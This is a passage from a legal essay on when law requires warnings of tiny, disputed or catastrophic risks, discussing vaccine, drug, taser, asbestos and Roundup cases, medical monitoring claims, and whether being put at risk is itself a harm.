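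Six months before the clinic, the US Surgeon General had reported that the vaccine itself caused less than one case of polio per million doses, mostly in adults. Wyeth put this information in a leaflet with each bottle of a hundred doses. The pharmacist who ran the clinic did not read the leaflet, and the posters had no information about any risk.

Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was not unreasonable. The judges refused to decide the question on statistics alone. They said a manufacturer need not warn of a risk that is trifling compared with the benefit, but must warn when the risk's severity and probability together call for "a true choice judgment". They cited an earlier case about a deodorant that endangered only a minuscule number of users. For the vaccine, posters, advertisements or a form to sign would have been enough, and none of these would have been a heavy burden.

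The court decided the case by comparing the risk of polio from the vaccine with the risk of catching it naturally. Official estimates put natural polio among adults at about 0.9 cases per million in 1962, so the court thought Davis was about as likely to catch polio without the vaccine as from it. In *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, Friedman objects that the judges compared the risk from a single dose with only one year of natural risk, although the vaccine protects for life. At a constant 0.9 per million a year, the natural risk over forty more years would total about 36 per million.

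He is right about the comparison, though the true gap was probably smaller, because the vaccine's risk to adults was higher than the average for all ages and natural polio was disappearing. Only 33 people in the United States caught polio in 1970, according to the Fifth Circuit's 1974 decision in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*. The case concerned one of them, a baby in Texas whose mother had received no warning. The court called the danger "statistically miniscule" but upheld an award of $200,000. A critic published by the Cato Institute replied that a warning would hardly have changed the family's mind during a local polio epidemic.

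Hand's formula does not explain *Davis* very well. On the court's own figures, a person who refused the vaccine would have exchanged one risk for another of about the same size, so a warning would have averted almost no harm overall. If the vaccine's risk is counted alone, a printed warning seems well worth its cost, since avoiding a one in a million risk of death is worth $10 a dose at $10 million a life, and avoiding the same risk of paralysis might be worth nearly as much. The judges required the warning because the two risks were so close that the choice belonged to Davis.

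Davis could have avoided the vaccine's risk completely by declining it, and the clinic could have warned him as he stood in the queue. A person who lives within reach of a catastrophe that somebody else's activity might cause cannot decline the risk, and nobody is offering her a benefit in return. She may still want to know, perhaps to vote or protest, but the drug cases protect a patient's decision about what goes into his own body. Liability in *Davis* and *Reyes* was also strict, so neither claimant had to prove that Wyeth had been careless. The two cases show that a one-in-a-million risk can require a warning, but not that everybody exposed to such a risk is owed one.

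### When the loss is enormous

If severity can make up for low probability without limit, a big enough disaster seems to require a warning however low its probability. Suppose somebody alleges that an experiment has a one in a billion chance each year of killing all eight billion people alive. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $80 million a year. A warning that reduced that loss by only 0.1% would be worth $80,000, more than many warnings cost. Yet anyone can invent a one in a billion chance, and inventing a larger disaster would justify a warning at even lower odds. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger talks a man out of his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

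There may be no good reason to believe the figures, but someone who did believe them could accept the conclusion, because $80,000 is not much to spend on a real one-in-a-billion threat to everyone.

One reply is to set a minimum probability, below which even a terrible harm does not count. Lord Reid's test supports this approach, since it excludes a "mere possibility" that would never influence a reasonable person. A minimum would also let people know roughly when they must warn. But the outcome could then depend on the period over which the probability is measured. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is about 1 in 3.7 million for a single day and nearly 1 in 100 over a century. A court would have to specify the period, and a defendant who created the risk every day should not escape the duty by having each day judged separately. *Davis* also illustrates judges' dislike of fixed numerical limits.

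Another reply is to discount estimates that rest on little evidence. Suppose an alarmist raises his predicted death toll from a million to a billion without new evidence. The larger claim needs more proof, so a sensible listener would give it a lower probability. If she thinks it a thousand times less likely, the expected loss stays the same, and the alarmist gains nothing by exaggerating. At such low probabilities, it may also be just as plausible that the warning itself would do the damage, for example by starting a deadly panic.

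Discounting a weak estimate does not always favour the defendant, because the estimate can be too low as well as too high. If an engineer calculates a one in a billion chance of failure, the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation may be far greater than one in a billion. How a court should choose between rival experts is a separate problem, but a court cannot treat an uncertain probability as zero.

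The third reply is that the burden of a warning includes more than the price of printing it. Suppose the $1 million warning in the earlier example costs $200,000 to send to a hundred million people, and each spends ten seconds reading it. Together they lose almost 280,000 hours, worth about $5.6 million at $20 an hour. A warning that seemed well worth giving now costs several times what it saves. Some readers would also be frightened needlessly, and others might protect themselves in ways that did more harm than the original risk.

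The burden grows when many defendants face the same rule. If every activity with a one in a million chance of disaster needed its own notice, people would stop reading notices, including those about icy roads and faulty brakes. Each new warning would then make the others less effective at preventing harm. The chief officer at Battersea Park made a modest version of this argument when he said visitors pay little attention to signs. The trial judge rejected it, and Stewart did not need to rely on it.

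The vaccine litigation gives some evidence of a different harm. The Cato Institute's critic reported that manufacturers responded to *Reyes* by writing increasingly elaborate leaflets and withdrew from promoting vaccines. Friedman believes that *Davis* discouraged companies from developing new vaccines and so caused many deaths, though he admits that nobody can estimate the number accurately. If he is even partly right, the calculation should include those deaths too.

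This last reply is the most useful of the three because it needs no arbitrary minimum probability and explains why courts can require one warning without requiring a million. But it is a weak objection to warning a few people who can do a lot to protect themselves. A letter to the hundred households below a dam of doubtful safety would take little of anyone's attention, and could save most of them if they had somewhere else to stay.

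## Warnings about risks that experts dispute

If a dam's engineers all think it is weak, the owner has little doubt about whether to warn the households below. If half of them think it is sound, the owner has to decide whether the other half's doubts justify a warning. Courts have seldom decided whether someone must warn strangers about a disputed risk, but they have often decided whether manufacturers must warn about one, because product-liability law, which makes sellers pay when defective products injure people, treats a missing warning as a defect.

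Companies owe these duties to the people who use their products or the doctors who prescribe them. A related rule in securities law protects investors. Neither protects a stranger who merely lives near the danger. The cases help her mainly by showing how much evidence judges expect before they require a company to disclose a risk.

### One child in *The Lancet*

Michael Finn was born in June 1969 and soon developed severe diarrhoea and a spreading rash. A dermatologist diagnosed a rare and often fatal disease and prescribed high doses of Diodoquin, a drug made by G. D. Searle. Drugs in Diodoquin's chemical family were then the only known treatment. In 1971 Finn's mother noticed that he had trouble seeing, and he later went almost completely blind.

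Justice Richardson recounted the evidence against Searle in the Supreme Court of California's *Finn v. G. D. Searle & Co* (1984). In 1966 two doctors had reported in *The Lancet* that a child with the same disease suffered optic nerve damage after long treatment with large doses of Diodoquin. A 1968 report linked similar damage to Vioform, a related drug. In 1971 another doctor connected Vioform with a nervous disease that sometimes affected the eyes.

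Searle's medical director had considered the 1966 report, but he could not tell whether the drug or the disease had harmed the child. Three experts supported him at the trial, including a former official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Searle's witnesses also thought Vioform was too different from Diodoquin for its side effects to count as evidence about Diodoquin.

The jury found for Searle, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Later judges cite the case when they hold that one report is too little to require a warning, but Richardson did not quite decide that. The two sides had also disputed whether Diodoquin caused the blindness, so the jurors may have had other reasons for their verdict. The appeal was mainly about the jury instructions. Finn's lawyers had asked the trial judge to tell jurors that Searle must warn of "possible" side effects. The judge deleted "possible"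 and told them that Searle only had to take reasonable care to warn of foreseeable dangers.

Richardson approved of the changes. He wrote that evidence that a product causes an injury ranges from very vague to nearly certain, and that a single isolated report "may not require a warning". Otherwise doctors would receive too many warnings, a familiar problem. He added that the strength of the evidence should also affect a warning's content, so a company could issue a cautious note when the evidence of a link is weak.

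Searle had thought that one patient was not enough to justify a warning. It eventually added a warning against prolonged high doses on the strength of a few patients, after it had reconsidered the earlier reports and learned of Finn's case and another like it.

It is uncertain how much an earlier warning would have helped. In October 1971 Finn's eye doctor called Searle, and one of the company's doctors told him about the possible link. Finn's mother was told that the drug might be blinding her son, and she stopped giving it to him on medical advice. When his symptoms promptly returned, she started giving it to him again.

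### Known or knowable

Carl Anderson was an electrician at a naval shipyard in California from 1941 to 1976. He said he developed the lung disease asbestosis from working near men installing and removing asbestos insulation. Of the people in these cases, he comes closest to being a bystander. The manufacturers wanted to prove that even the leading scientists of the time could not have known the products were dangerous at the concentrations involved.

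In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the Supreme Court of California let manufacturers present evidence that they could not have known of a risk. Justice Panelli held that a manufacturer must warn of a risk only if it was "known or knowable" from the best generally recognised science when it sold the product. A few other courts, including Missouri's in 1984, had held manufacturers liable regardless of why they had not warned. Panelli thought this would turn manufacturers into insurers, and asked how anyone could warn of something unknowable. Because he was deciding only what evidence a jury could hear, he did not weigh the medical research on asbestos.

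He explained that a company whose own tests contradict those of other scientists may be able to defend its silence in negligence by showing that it reasonably trusted its results. Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, the company must still warn of dangers known to the scientific community. The created-hazard rule is part of negligence, so a stranger who relies on it faces this defence, while a customer can avoid it by suing in strict liability.

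The Supreme Court of California extended the strict rule to prescription drugs in *Carlin v. Superior Court (Upjohn Co.)* (1996). Wilma Carlin said that Halcion, Upjohn's sleeping pill, had injured her physically and mentally. Upjohn asked the court to reject her claim before anyone had presented evidence, and the court refused. Justice Mosk wrote that a company could not excuse its failure to warn by showing that the rest of its industry had not warned either. But Upjohn could still argue at trial that the link between Halcion and such injuries had been too speculative for a competent scientist to blame the drug. It would also have a complete defence if it had given the FDA all the data on a known risk and the agency had refused to allow a warning.

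Justice Kennard agreed only in part. She found that the phrases Mosk had used to explain "knowable" did not all mean the same thing, and she feared that companies would have to warn of any risk that might exist. She would have let a company defend itself by proving that it had acted reasonably in not warning.

Her complaint about the wording is strongest when experts are divided. The view of a minority, however distinguished, may not be enough if a danger must be "generally recognized", but the view of half the scientific community might be enough if the danger need only be known to that community. *Anderson* and *Carlin* do not resolve this because neither court had to apply the test to actual studies.

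### Four papers about a taser

The Ninth Circuit did have to apply it in *Rosa v. Taser International, Inc.* (2012). In August 2004, police in Del Rey Oaks, California, tried to arrest Michael Rosa, who had taken methamphetamine and was shouting in the street. Two officers shocked him about a dozen times with tasers. He stopped breathing soon after they handcuffed him, and he died in hospital. His death was later linked to metabolic acidosis, in which lactic acid from exertion builds up faster than the body can clear it and makes the heart more likely to stop.

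His family argued that the manufacturer should have warned police that repeated shocks could raise the acid to fatal levels. Judge O'Scannlain asked what anyone could have known in December 2003, when the company distributed the weapon. The family relied mainly on four papers:

| Paper | What it added | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Heart experiment, 1966 | Acidosis makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely | It did not involve tasers, and its authors doubted that the results applied to people |
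| Study of five cardiac arrests in custody, 1999 | A long struggle with police may cause fatal acidosis | None of the cases involved a taser, and doctors had measured lactic acid in only one |
| *Lancet* article, 2001 | Tasers might contribute to such deaths by upsetting the body's acid balance | The authors did not test the idea and said that there was too little information |
| Defence Department report, 1999 | Deaths after taser use "may be due to acidosis" | It did not establish the cause, and it became public only after Rosa died |

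O'Scannlain held that even together the papers did not justify a trial. Only the last two connected tasers with acidosis, and both offered an untested hypothesis. The study that most strongly supported the family, an experiment on pigs, was first presented several months after Rosa's death.

The law blog Appellate Strategist welcomed the decision, complaining that claimants' experts often take old papers about something else and use hindsight to assemble a conclusion that scientists reached only later. That is a reasonable worry, but the 2001 article had already suggested the connection without hindsight. The family lost because nobody had yet checked whether the suggestion was right.

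In *Davis*, the same federal appeals court had required a warning about a measured risk of less than one in a million. The taser risk could have been much larger, but nobody had estimated it. So a company may have to warn about a tiny measured risk but not about an unmeasured one that could be greater. Hand's formula would not make this distinction, since an uncertain probability still adds to the expected loss. With the distinction, though, companies know to look for measurements of risk in the scientific literature.

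It could also reward a company for not looking for risks. O'Scannlain accepted that a manufacturer may be negligent if it tests too little, but the family had no evidence of that. Before Rosa's death, people worried mostly that a taser might disturb the heart immediately, and the company had spent a lot of money testing for that risk.

### What drug labels and investors require

Under the FDA's drug warning standard, in the 1996 wording that Mosk quoted in *Carlin*, a manufacturer had to add a warning as soon as there was "reasonable evidence of an association" between the drug and a serious hazard, even if nobody had proved that the drug caused the hazard. The current rule refers to a "causal association". Mosk also described rules that kept theoretical hazards and differences of expert opinion off the label.

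The standard requires much less than proof but more than a plausible theory. The 2001 article about tasers would probably not have met it, because the article gave a reason to look for an association but did not find one. Diodoquin is harder to judge, since one patient lost his sight while taking the drug, but his disease might also explain the loss.

Companies must sometimes disclose even weaker evidence to investors. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered reports that some people had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, a cold remedy made by Matrixx. Shareholders said the company had misled them by making optimistic statements without disclosing the reports. Matrixx replied that there were too few cases to be statistically significant, meaning that chance remained a plausible explanation.

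The justices unanimously refused to make statistical significance a fixed requirement. They reasoned that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so a sensible investor might too. A few reports would not always matter, and companies did not have to publish everything investors might like to know. But a company that chose to speak could not leave out facts if the omission made its statements misleading.

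A stranger can use *Matrixx* to answer the argument that a risk is imaginary until a study reaches statistical significance. The rest of the rule is harder for her to use. An investor may reasonably sell shares because of a scare that later proves false, since the scare alone can lower the share price, but a false scare about a product does not physically harm the people living next door.

### Roundup and the divided regulators

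Official bodies have disagreed for more than ten years about whether glyphosate, for decades the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, causes cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first approved Roundup's label, without a cancer warning, in 1974, and since 1991 it has repeatedly found that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. But in 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. The EPA reviewed glyphosate again and kept its view, although a federal appeals court set aside its 2020 decision on the chemical.

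IARC and regulators disagree partly because they ask different questions. IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators are more concerned with the amounts people actually encounter. A warning based on IARC's answer could therefore be accurate and still mislead a gardener about her own risk.

Many juries have nevertheless blamed Monsanto for giving no warning. In The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), the law professor Michael Herz counts a dozen juries that found Roundup had caused the claimants' cancers. Monsanto has won other trials, but it has settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion. Claimants had IARC's finding to support them, and they were much more successful than Rosa's family was with an untested hypothesis, even though most regulators disagreed with them.

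California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list, and the state added glyphosate after IARC's decision. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a divided Ninth Circuit held that requiring glyphosate sellers to give the cancer warning violated their freedom of speech. American governments have more power to require a business to make a statement when it is purely factual and uncontroversial. The majority thought this warning was neither, even in a version that mentioned the EPA's contrary view.

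The case makes it harder to legally compel warnings about disputed risks, because the dispute itself becomes an objection to the warning. The case may matter less in tort, where no official drafts the warning and a defendant can describe the disagreement as it sees fit. The defendant might still argue that a verdict against it for staying silent compels it to speak.

The Supreme Court dealt with a different objection in *Durnell*, that federal law preempts, or displaces, state law. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood, after using Roundup for about twenty years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn him. On June 25, 2026, the justices ruled seven to two that federal law barred his claim.

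The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" its own. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the EPA approves a pesticide's label only after deciding that it contains every necessary health warning, and that the manufacturer must then use that label until the agency approves or requires another. He concluded that a verdict punishing Monsanto for omitting a cancer warning would require a different label from the federal one. He relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, an earlier decision that gave the same effect to the FDA's approval of medical devices.

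Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that the statute prohibits selling a pesticide without adequate warnings. In her view Missouri law required the same thing, so its requirement was neither additional nor different. Under the statute, registration is also no defence to an offence and is only initial evidence that a label complies. Jackson cited a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999. The agency soon decided that the label should have warned users about leaks, and it fined Monsanto. She also found six occasions when the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval.

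Kavanaugh answered that the agency had better ways to deal with new evidence. Manufacturers must report it, the EPA can demand a new label, and anyone can petition for a change and go to court if the agency refuses. He thought it unfair to penalise a company for using the label the government had required. His argument depends on the agency being attentive. Jackson valued lawsuits partly because they push companies to find out about injuries and keep their labels up to date.

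The Court decided who sets the label but did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Kavanaugh described the EPA's findings, but his reasoning would have barred Durnell's claim even if those findings were wrong, as long as the agency had not changed the label. Jackson would have kept the verdict without making a scientific finding of her own.

Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026) reported that the decision effectively ended thousands of state claims. Kavanaugh noted that it does not prevent a state from banning the product. Herz expects claimants to continue with other legal theories, and he reads the ruling narrowly, as an interpretation of one clause in one statute. Kavanaugh pointed out that several other federal statutes have similar clauses, so the ruling may also matter for products covered by those statutes. But if no federal agency approves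 a warning and no statute excludes state requirements, a defendant cannot rely on this reasoning.

### When the company says that the risk is real

In all these cases the company denied the danger or said nobody could have known of it. Another defendant might itself have the best evidence of the risk, or might have told the public that the risk is real, as some heads of AI companies have done.

A company is in a worse position when the evidence of danger is in its own files, because it cannot say that it was unaware of that evidence. The taser company could say that it had not seen the Defence Department's report when it sold the weapon, and O'Scannlain doubted that an unpublished document counted as accepted knowledge anyway. In a separate opinion in *Anderson*, Mosk proposed that a manufacturer that actually knew of a danger should not be able to introduce evidence of what other scientists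 thought. The majority did not adopt his rule, but the rule has a clear rationale. Published science helps to show what a company should have known, and a court does not need to infer that once the company's own documents show what it did know.

A company's public statement that its activity could kill people seems to be even simpler proof that it knew of the risk. The duty in section 321 depends on what the defendant realised or should have realised, and courts generally admit a defendant's own words as evidence against it. A company that has made such a statement can hardly claim that it never thought of the risk, so it loses the defence that helped the police in *Tindall*.

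A company official's belief that a risk exists is not itself evidence of the risk, but it may rest on evidence that the public lacks. Suppose the director of a factory that releases a suspected toxin into a river tells a newspaper that he thinks the toxin causes cancer. If he has read only the two published studies on rats, his opinion adds nothing to the evidence the town already has. He may be anxious by temperament, or he may want stricter rules that would hurt a competitor. But if he has seen an unpublished third study, his remark points to evidence that the town lacks. A court should therefore ask what he based his statement on, and it can order the company to produce the documents.

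Even actual knowledge of a risk does not prove a breach. Panelli noted in *Anderson* that, at least under negligence, a manufacturer may know of a risk and still act reasonably in not warning of it. The director's statement shows that he took the danger seriously, but not how large the danger was or what a warning would have achieved. It does make a failure to investigate much harder to excuse, because a person who says that his factory may be poisoning a town will struggle to explain why he did not test the water.

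The other objection is that people will say less about risks if their candour can be used against them. If the director's interview could help someone win a lawsuit against the factory, its lawyers will tell him not to give another, and the town will learn less. American evidence law already reflects a version of this argument. In 2009 the taser company began warning police about acidosis, and Rosa's family wanted to use that warning as evidence against the company. O'Scannlain excluded the warning under a rule that prevents claimants from using later safety measures as proof of fault. Without such a rule, a company might hesitate to improve a warning after an accident.

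The rule does not protect someone who speaks before anybody is hurt, which is when candour is most useful. Judges could extend it to cover these early statements, but excluding them completely would go too far, because a company could then tell legislators that a danger was serious and later tell a jury that it had never heard of it. Staying silent is also risky, since an internal memo may come out years later and look much worse than an interview.

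A defendant who has spoken openly can also argue that the statement was itself a warning. Whether it was adequate depends, as with the flares in *Montgomery*, on who received it and what they could still do about the risk.

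## Claims brought before anyone is hurt

A company can breach a duty to warn before anyone is hurt, but people usually cannot claim damages until they are hurt, because damages compensate for a loss. With a slow disease, the wait can last for decades. Some claimants have tried to avoid it by suing for the cost of medical check-ups, and others by asking for a court order instead of money.

### The snowmen of Grand Central

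Michael Buckley repaired pipes in the steam tunnels under Grand Central Terminal in New York. From 1985, he spent about an hour of each working day stripping off asbestos insulation. He and his colleagues came out so white with dust that they became known as the snowmen of Grand Central. Their employer, Metro-North, knew of the danger by 1986 but didn't tell them until a safety class in August 1987. Buckley's check-ups had found nothing wrong, but his two experts thought the dust had raised his risk of dying from cancer or another asbestos disease by between one and five percentage points.

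In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Company v. Buckley* (1997, on FindLaw), Buckley sued under a federal statute that lets railway workers recover for injuries caused by negligence. The railway admitted that it had negligently exposed him to asbestos and had not warned him. It disputed only whether he could recover anything while he was healthy, and the US Supreme Court decided that he could not.

All nine justices rejected his claim for emotional distress. Justice Breyer, writing for seven of them, noted that about 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. He doubted that jurors could tell whether someone's distress was reasonable when his chance of dying of cancer rose from, say, 23% to 28%.

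Buckley also wanted $950 a year for 36 years of extra check-ups, or $34,200. Breyer compared this with the average of about $12,500 that a group of asbestos manufacturers had paid to settle the claim of someone already injured by asbestos. Tens of millions of healthy people might have similar claims, and paying them could use up money that the sick would need. Federal rules also required employers to provide check-ups for workers exposed to asbestos, so some claimants would collect money for tests they could get anyway.

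The comparison of payments is the opinion's best argument because asbestos defendants could run out of money, but it has less force against a rich defendant with few potential claimants. Breyer rejected a lump sum payable regardless of insurance, but left open whether the statute might allow something more limited, such as a court-supervised fund. Justice Ginsburg, who would have allowed the claim for check-ups, complained that she could not tell what more a worker had to prove.

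### Dioxin, scarred lungs, cigarettes and lead

Several state courts have followed Breyer's reasoning, often going further than he did. In *Henry v. Dow Chemical Company* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2005), 173 people who had lived on the flood plain of the Tittabawassee River wanted Dow to pay for a programme to check them and thousands of their neighbours for diseases linked to dioxin. The state's environmental agency had identified Dow's Midland plant as the main source of dioxin in the soil. The residents said they were not claiming for any physical injury.

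The plaintiffs argued that having to pay for check-ups was itself an injury. Justice Corrigan replied that they had confused injury with damages. The money was a real loss, but they would spend it because of an illness that might never come, and Michigan law required a present injury to a person or property. She imagined a blacksmith's neighbours suing him in 1869 because his smoke made them fear for their health, and had little doubt that her predecessors would have rejected the claim.

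Corrigan argued that the rule lets judges determine quickly who has a claim. Without it, she said, they would have to decide how far from the river a claimant could live and how much medical research was enough. She noted that after West Virginia allowed such claims, lawyers there brought one on behalf of about 270,000 smokers with no diagnosed smoking-related disease. She thought the legislature should decide whether to change the law, since it could investigate the costs and had already put an agency in charge of industrial pollution.

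The objection that courts would struggle to draw lines is weaker than it looks, because judges and juries already have to decide how much exposure is enough when people fall ill and sue. The argument for leaving the matter to the legislature is stronger, because a monitoring programme for thousands of people looks a lot like public health policy, and a court hears only from the two sides in front of it.

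In England, even a physical change in the body may not be enough to support a claim. In *Rothwell v Chemical and Insulating Co* (2007), employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers had developed pleural plaques, small areas of scarring on the lining of the lungs. The plaques almost never cause symptoms, but they show that asbestos has reached the lungs. Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords* reports that English courts had accepted such claims for twenty years. The Lords ended the practice, holding that the plaques were an injury but too trivial to count as damage.

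The Lords also refused to treat the plaques, the workers' anxiety and their risk of future disease as damage when combined, because none of the three was damage on its own. One worker, Mr Grieves, had developed a depressive illness after learning of his plaques. The illness was damage, but the Lords did not think his employer could have foreseen it in a person of ordinary fortitude. On the day of the decision, Oliphant (2007) asked in *Johnston v NEI* what the workers might have recovered under their contracts of employment, since a contract claim does not depend on damage. Someone who has no contract with the defendant cannot bring such a claim. Scotland's parliament reversed the result for asbestos in 2009, which supports Corrigan's view that legislatures can act when they want to.

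According to Justia's *Caronia v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, long-time Marlboro smokers wanted Philip Morris to pay for a programme to detect lung cancer early. New York's highest court ruled in 2013 that the state recognised no such claim. The court considered it speculative that any particular smoker would fall ill, and it did not want to divert money from people who were already ill.

*The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2024) describes *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), a proposed class action on behalf of all the city's residents that sought a fund to check them for harm from lead in old water pipes. The Illinois Supreme Court dismissed the claim, stating that "an increased risk of harm is not an injury." Courts in New Hampshire and Delaware took the same position in 2023.

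### Courts that make the defendant pay for tests

In the 1980s, American courts began to allow claims for medical monitoring, meaning check-ups for people who have been exposed to a hazard but are not yet ill. A federal appeals court in Washington gave the usual justification in *Friends for All Children v. Lockheed* (1984), which concerned orphans who had survived an air crash in Vietnam. The court imagined a motorcyclist who runs a red light and knocks a man down. Doctors recommend tests for a head injury, which are expensive and find nothing. The court thought it obvious that the motorcyclist should pay for the tests, since the man needed them only because of the accident.

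New Jersey's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to polluted water in *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987). Chemicals had leaked from the town's landfill into the wells of 339 residents. The court upheld an award of about $8.2 million for medical check-ups but refused to compensate the residents for their increased risk of illness, which their experts could not quantify.

In *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), the highest court in Massachusetts accepted almost the same claim that New York's highest court later rejected. Rivkin Radler's *NY High Court Rejects Cause of Action for Medical Monitoring* notes that both cases involved healthy smokers, the same company and the same kind of lung cancer scan. The Massachusetts smokers presented evidence that smoking had already altered their tissues, though not enough to cause symptoms. The court treated those changes as sufficient, whereas the House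 of Lords had thought visible scars too trivial.

The American Law Institute has now sided with the courts that allow these claims. A draft of its rule from 2023, which Schwartz and Appel reproduce, requires a claimant to prove five things:

1. The defendant exposed her to a significantly increased risk of serious bodily harm.
2. The defendant acted wrongfully, and this caused her need for check-ups.
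3. Tests exist that can find the harm sooner and make treatment possible and useful.
4. The tests differ from those that doctors would recommend without the exposure.
5. Accepted medical practice treats the tests as reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce the harm.

The drafters did not set a figure for a significant increase. In one of their examples, a chemical raises a person's chance of cancer from 0.8% to 2%, an increase they considered well above the threshold. But they said that even a tripled risk may be insignificant if it is still tiny.

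Schwartz and Appel, defence lawyers and members of the Institute, opposed the rule. They point out that the drafters themselves listed only 16 states and the District of Columbia as allowing or appearing to allow such claims, and 19 as refusing or appearing to refuse them. Other opponents counted 14 acceptances and 28 refusals. The totals differ because many of the decisions are unclear, but the rule is not the majority position on either count.

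The American Law Institute's members approved a revised draft in May 2024. A motion to replace the monitoring rule failed the same day, according to the institute's *Daily Update* (2024). WashU Law's *ALI Approves Final Torts Miscellaneous Provisions Volume* (2025) reports that the whole volume received final approval a year later. Lawyers can cite the volume, but no state court has to follow it.

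### Check-ups for a catastrophe

The Institute's 2023 draft rule covers some claims that older decisions would not. Florida, Pennsylvania and West Virginia require exposure to a "proven hazardous substance", so residents who drink a suspected toxin cannot recover while scientists disagree about whether it is toxic. The draft drops this requirement and can apply to any wrongful conduct that significantly increases the risk of serious bodily harm, whether or not a substance is involved.

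A catastrophe still fits the rule badly. Medical monitoring works because a disease often leaves traces in the body before it becomes untreatable, but a flood, an explosion or a war leaves no such traces in its future victims.

The closest equivalent to medical monitoring would be to monitor the hazard itself. Suppose a dam might fail because its owner carelessly let it weaken. Gauges in the wall could detect movement, and sirens could give the hundred households downstream an hour to leave. The argument for making the owner pay is much like the one in *Friends for All Children*, since the households need the equipment only because of the owner's carelessness. In a related German case, a Peruvian farmer sued the energy company RWE for part of the cost of protecting his home from a flood.

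An American court would have to stretch the law to reach this result. The Institute's rule covers medical expenses and measures need by medical practice, and because one set of gauges serves everybody, no household has its own expense to claim. However, the requirement that early detection be useful would carry over well. Gauges help if a dam fails slowly and the people below it have somewhere to go, but not if it would burst without notice, just as a test does not help if the disease is untreatable.

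The size of a catastrophe could also count against the claimant. A comment in the 2023 draft suggests that courts might excuse a defendant who exposed a vast number of people, if liability would be practically unlimited or would leave too little money for those who later fell ill. The drafters admitted that existing cases gave this idea little support. It would make little sense for sirens, because equipment that protects a million people may cost hardly more than equipment that protects a thousand. It is easier to defend for medical scans, because each extra claimant needs another scan and so adds to the cost.

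### Is being put at risk already a harm?

All these courts except the one in Massachusetts assumed that a person at risk has not yet suffered any physical harm. Some philosophers disagree. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), Claire Finkelstein argues that people have an interest in being free of risk and are worse off when someone puts them at risk, even if they are never hurt. She calls this "risk harm" to distinguish it from the "outcome harm" of being hurt.

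Everyday judgments support her view. Nobody would swap places with Buckley, and many people in his position would pay to remove the added risk. A house below a weak dam is a worse place to live than the same house below a sound one, even if the weak dam never breaks.

Stephen Perry rejects this conclusion in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). An expert who says that Buckley has an extra 5% chance of dying may mean that five more workers in every hundred with his exposure will die, which is a fact about the group. Buckley may not be one of the five, and if he lives to ninety in good health, it is hard to say how the dust harmed him. Or the expert may be describing how strongly the evidence supports a prediction, and the strength of that evidence does not harm Buckley either. On this view, people dislike risks because of what they may lead to, so there is no need to count the risk as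 a second harm.

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek gives a different reason for objecting to risk. If someone hides traps in a field and a walker crosses it without stepping on any, she is unhurt and may never hear about the traps, but some of the paths open to her were no longer safe. Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk similarly takes away safe options and so reduces a person's control over her own life. This seems to me the best case for treating risk as harmful, because it identifies something that changed for the walker even though she was not physically hurt.

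Adriana Placani also argues, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017), that being put at risk can be harmful in itself. Thomas Rowe replies to views of this kind in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (2021). He objects that harming a person means interfering with her interests, and a probability cannot interfere with anything. The traps in Oberdiek's field close off some paths because they are real objects that would injure anyone who stepped on them. If the walker had good reason to fear traps but there were none, every path would be safe.

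Rowe's objection matters most when nobody knows whether the hazard exists. Suppose a factory puts a compound that might cause cancer into a town's drinking water, and research five years later shows that the compound is harmless. If risk is a harm, either a harmless compound injured the town or the research removed the injury, and both are hard to accept. The town did suffer real losses, such as worry and the price of bottled water, but the suspicion caused them. The factory may also have acted wrongly by taking a chance with people's health. One can criticise it for that without claiming that it harmed anyone, just as the law punishes reckless drivers who hit nobody.

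Paying damages for risk would also shift their purpose from compensating injury toward deterring carelessness. If a company wrongfully exposes a million people to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and a court values each life at $10 million, each person would receive $1,000 and the company would pay $1 billion. The award would give the company a strong reason to be careful, and the people exposed would be paid before the harm could kill them. But most of them would never be hurt, and the roughly 100 expected to die would have only $1,000 each unless a second suit were allowed. The court would also need a figure for the risk, which was missing in *Ayers* and would probably be missing for a disputed catastrophe.

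### Who may ask a federal court for protection

A claimant who has not been hurt may care less about money than about making the defendant stop the activity, or at least warn people about it. In a US federal court, she must first show that she has standing, meaning a real or sufficiently imminent injury that the defendant caused and that the court can redress. State courts have their own rules, some of which are looser.

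The Supreme Court took a strict view of imminence in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups feared that the government would use a new surveillance law to intercept their conversations with people abroad. Some had paid to travel and talk in person instead. By five votes to four, the justices held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on a long series of guesses about what officials and judges would do. They also held that the claimants could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm that was too speculative. But the majority acknowledged in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as enough.

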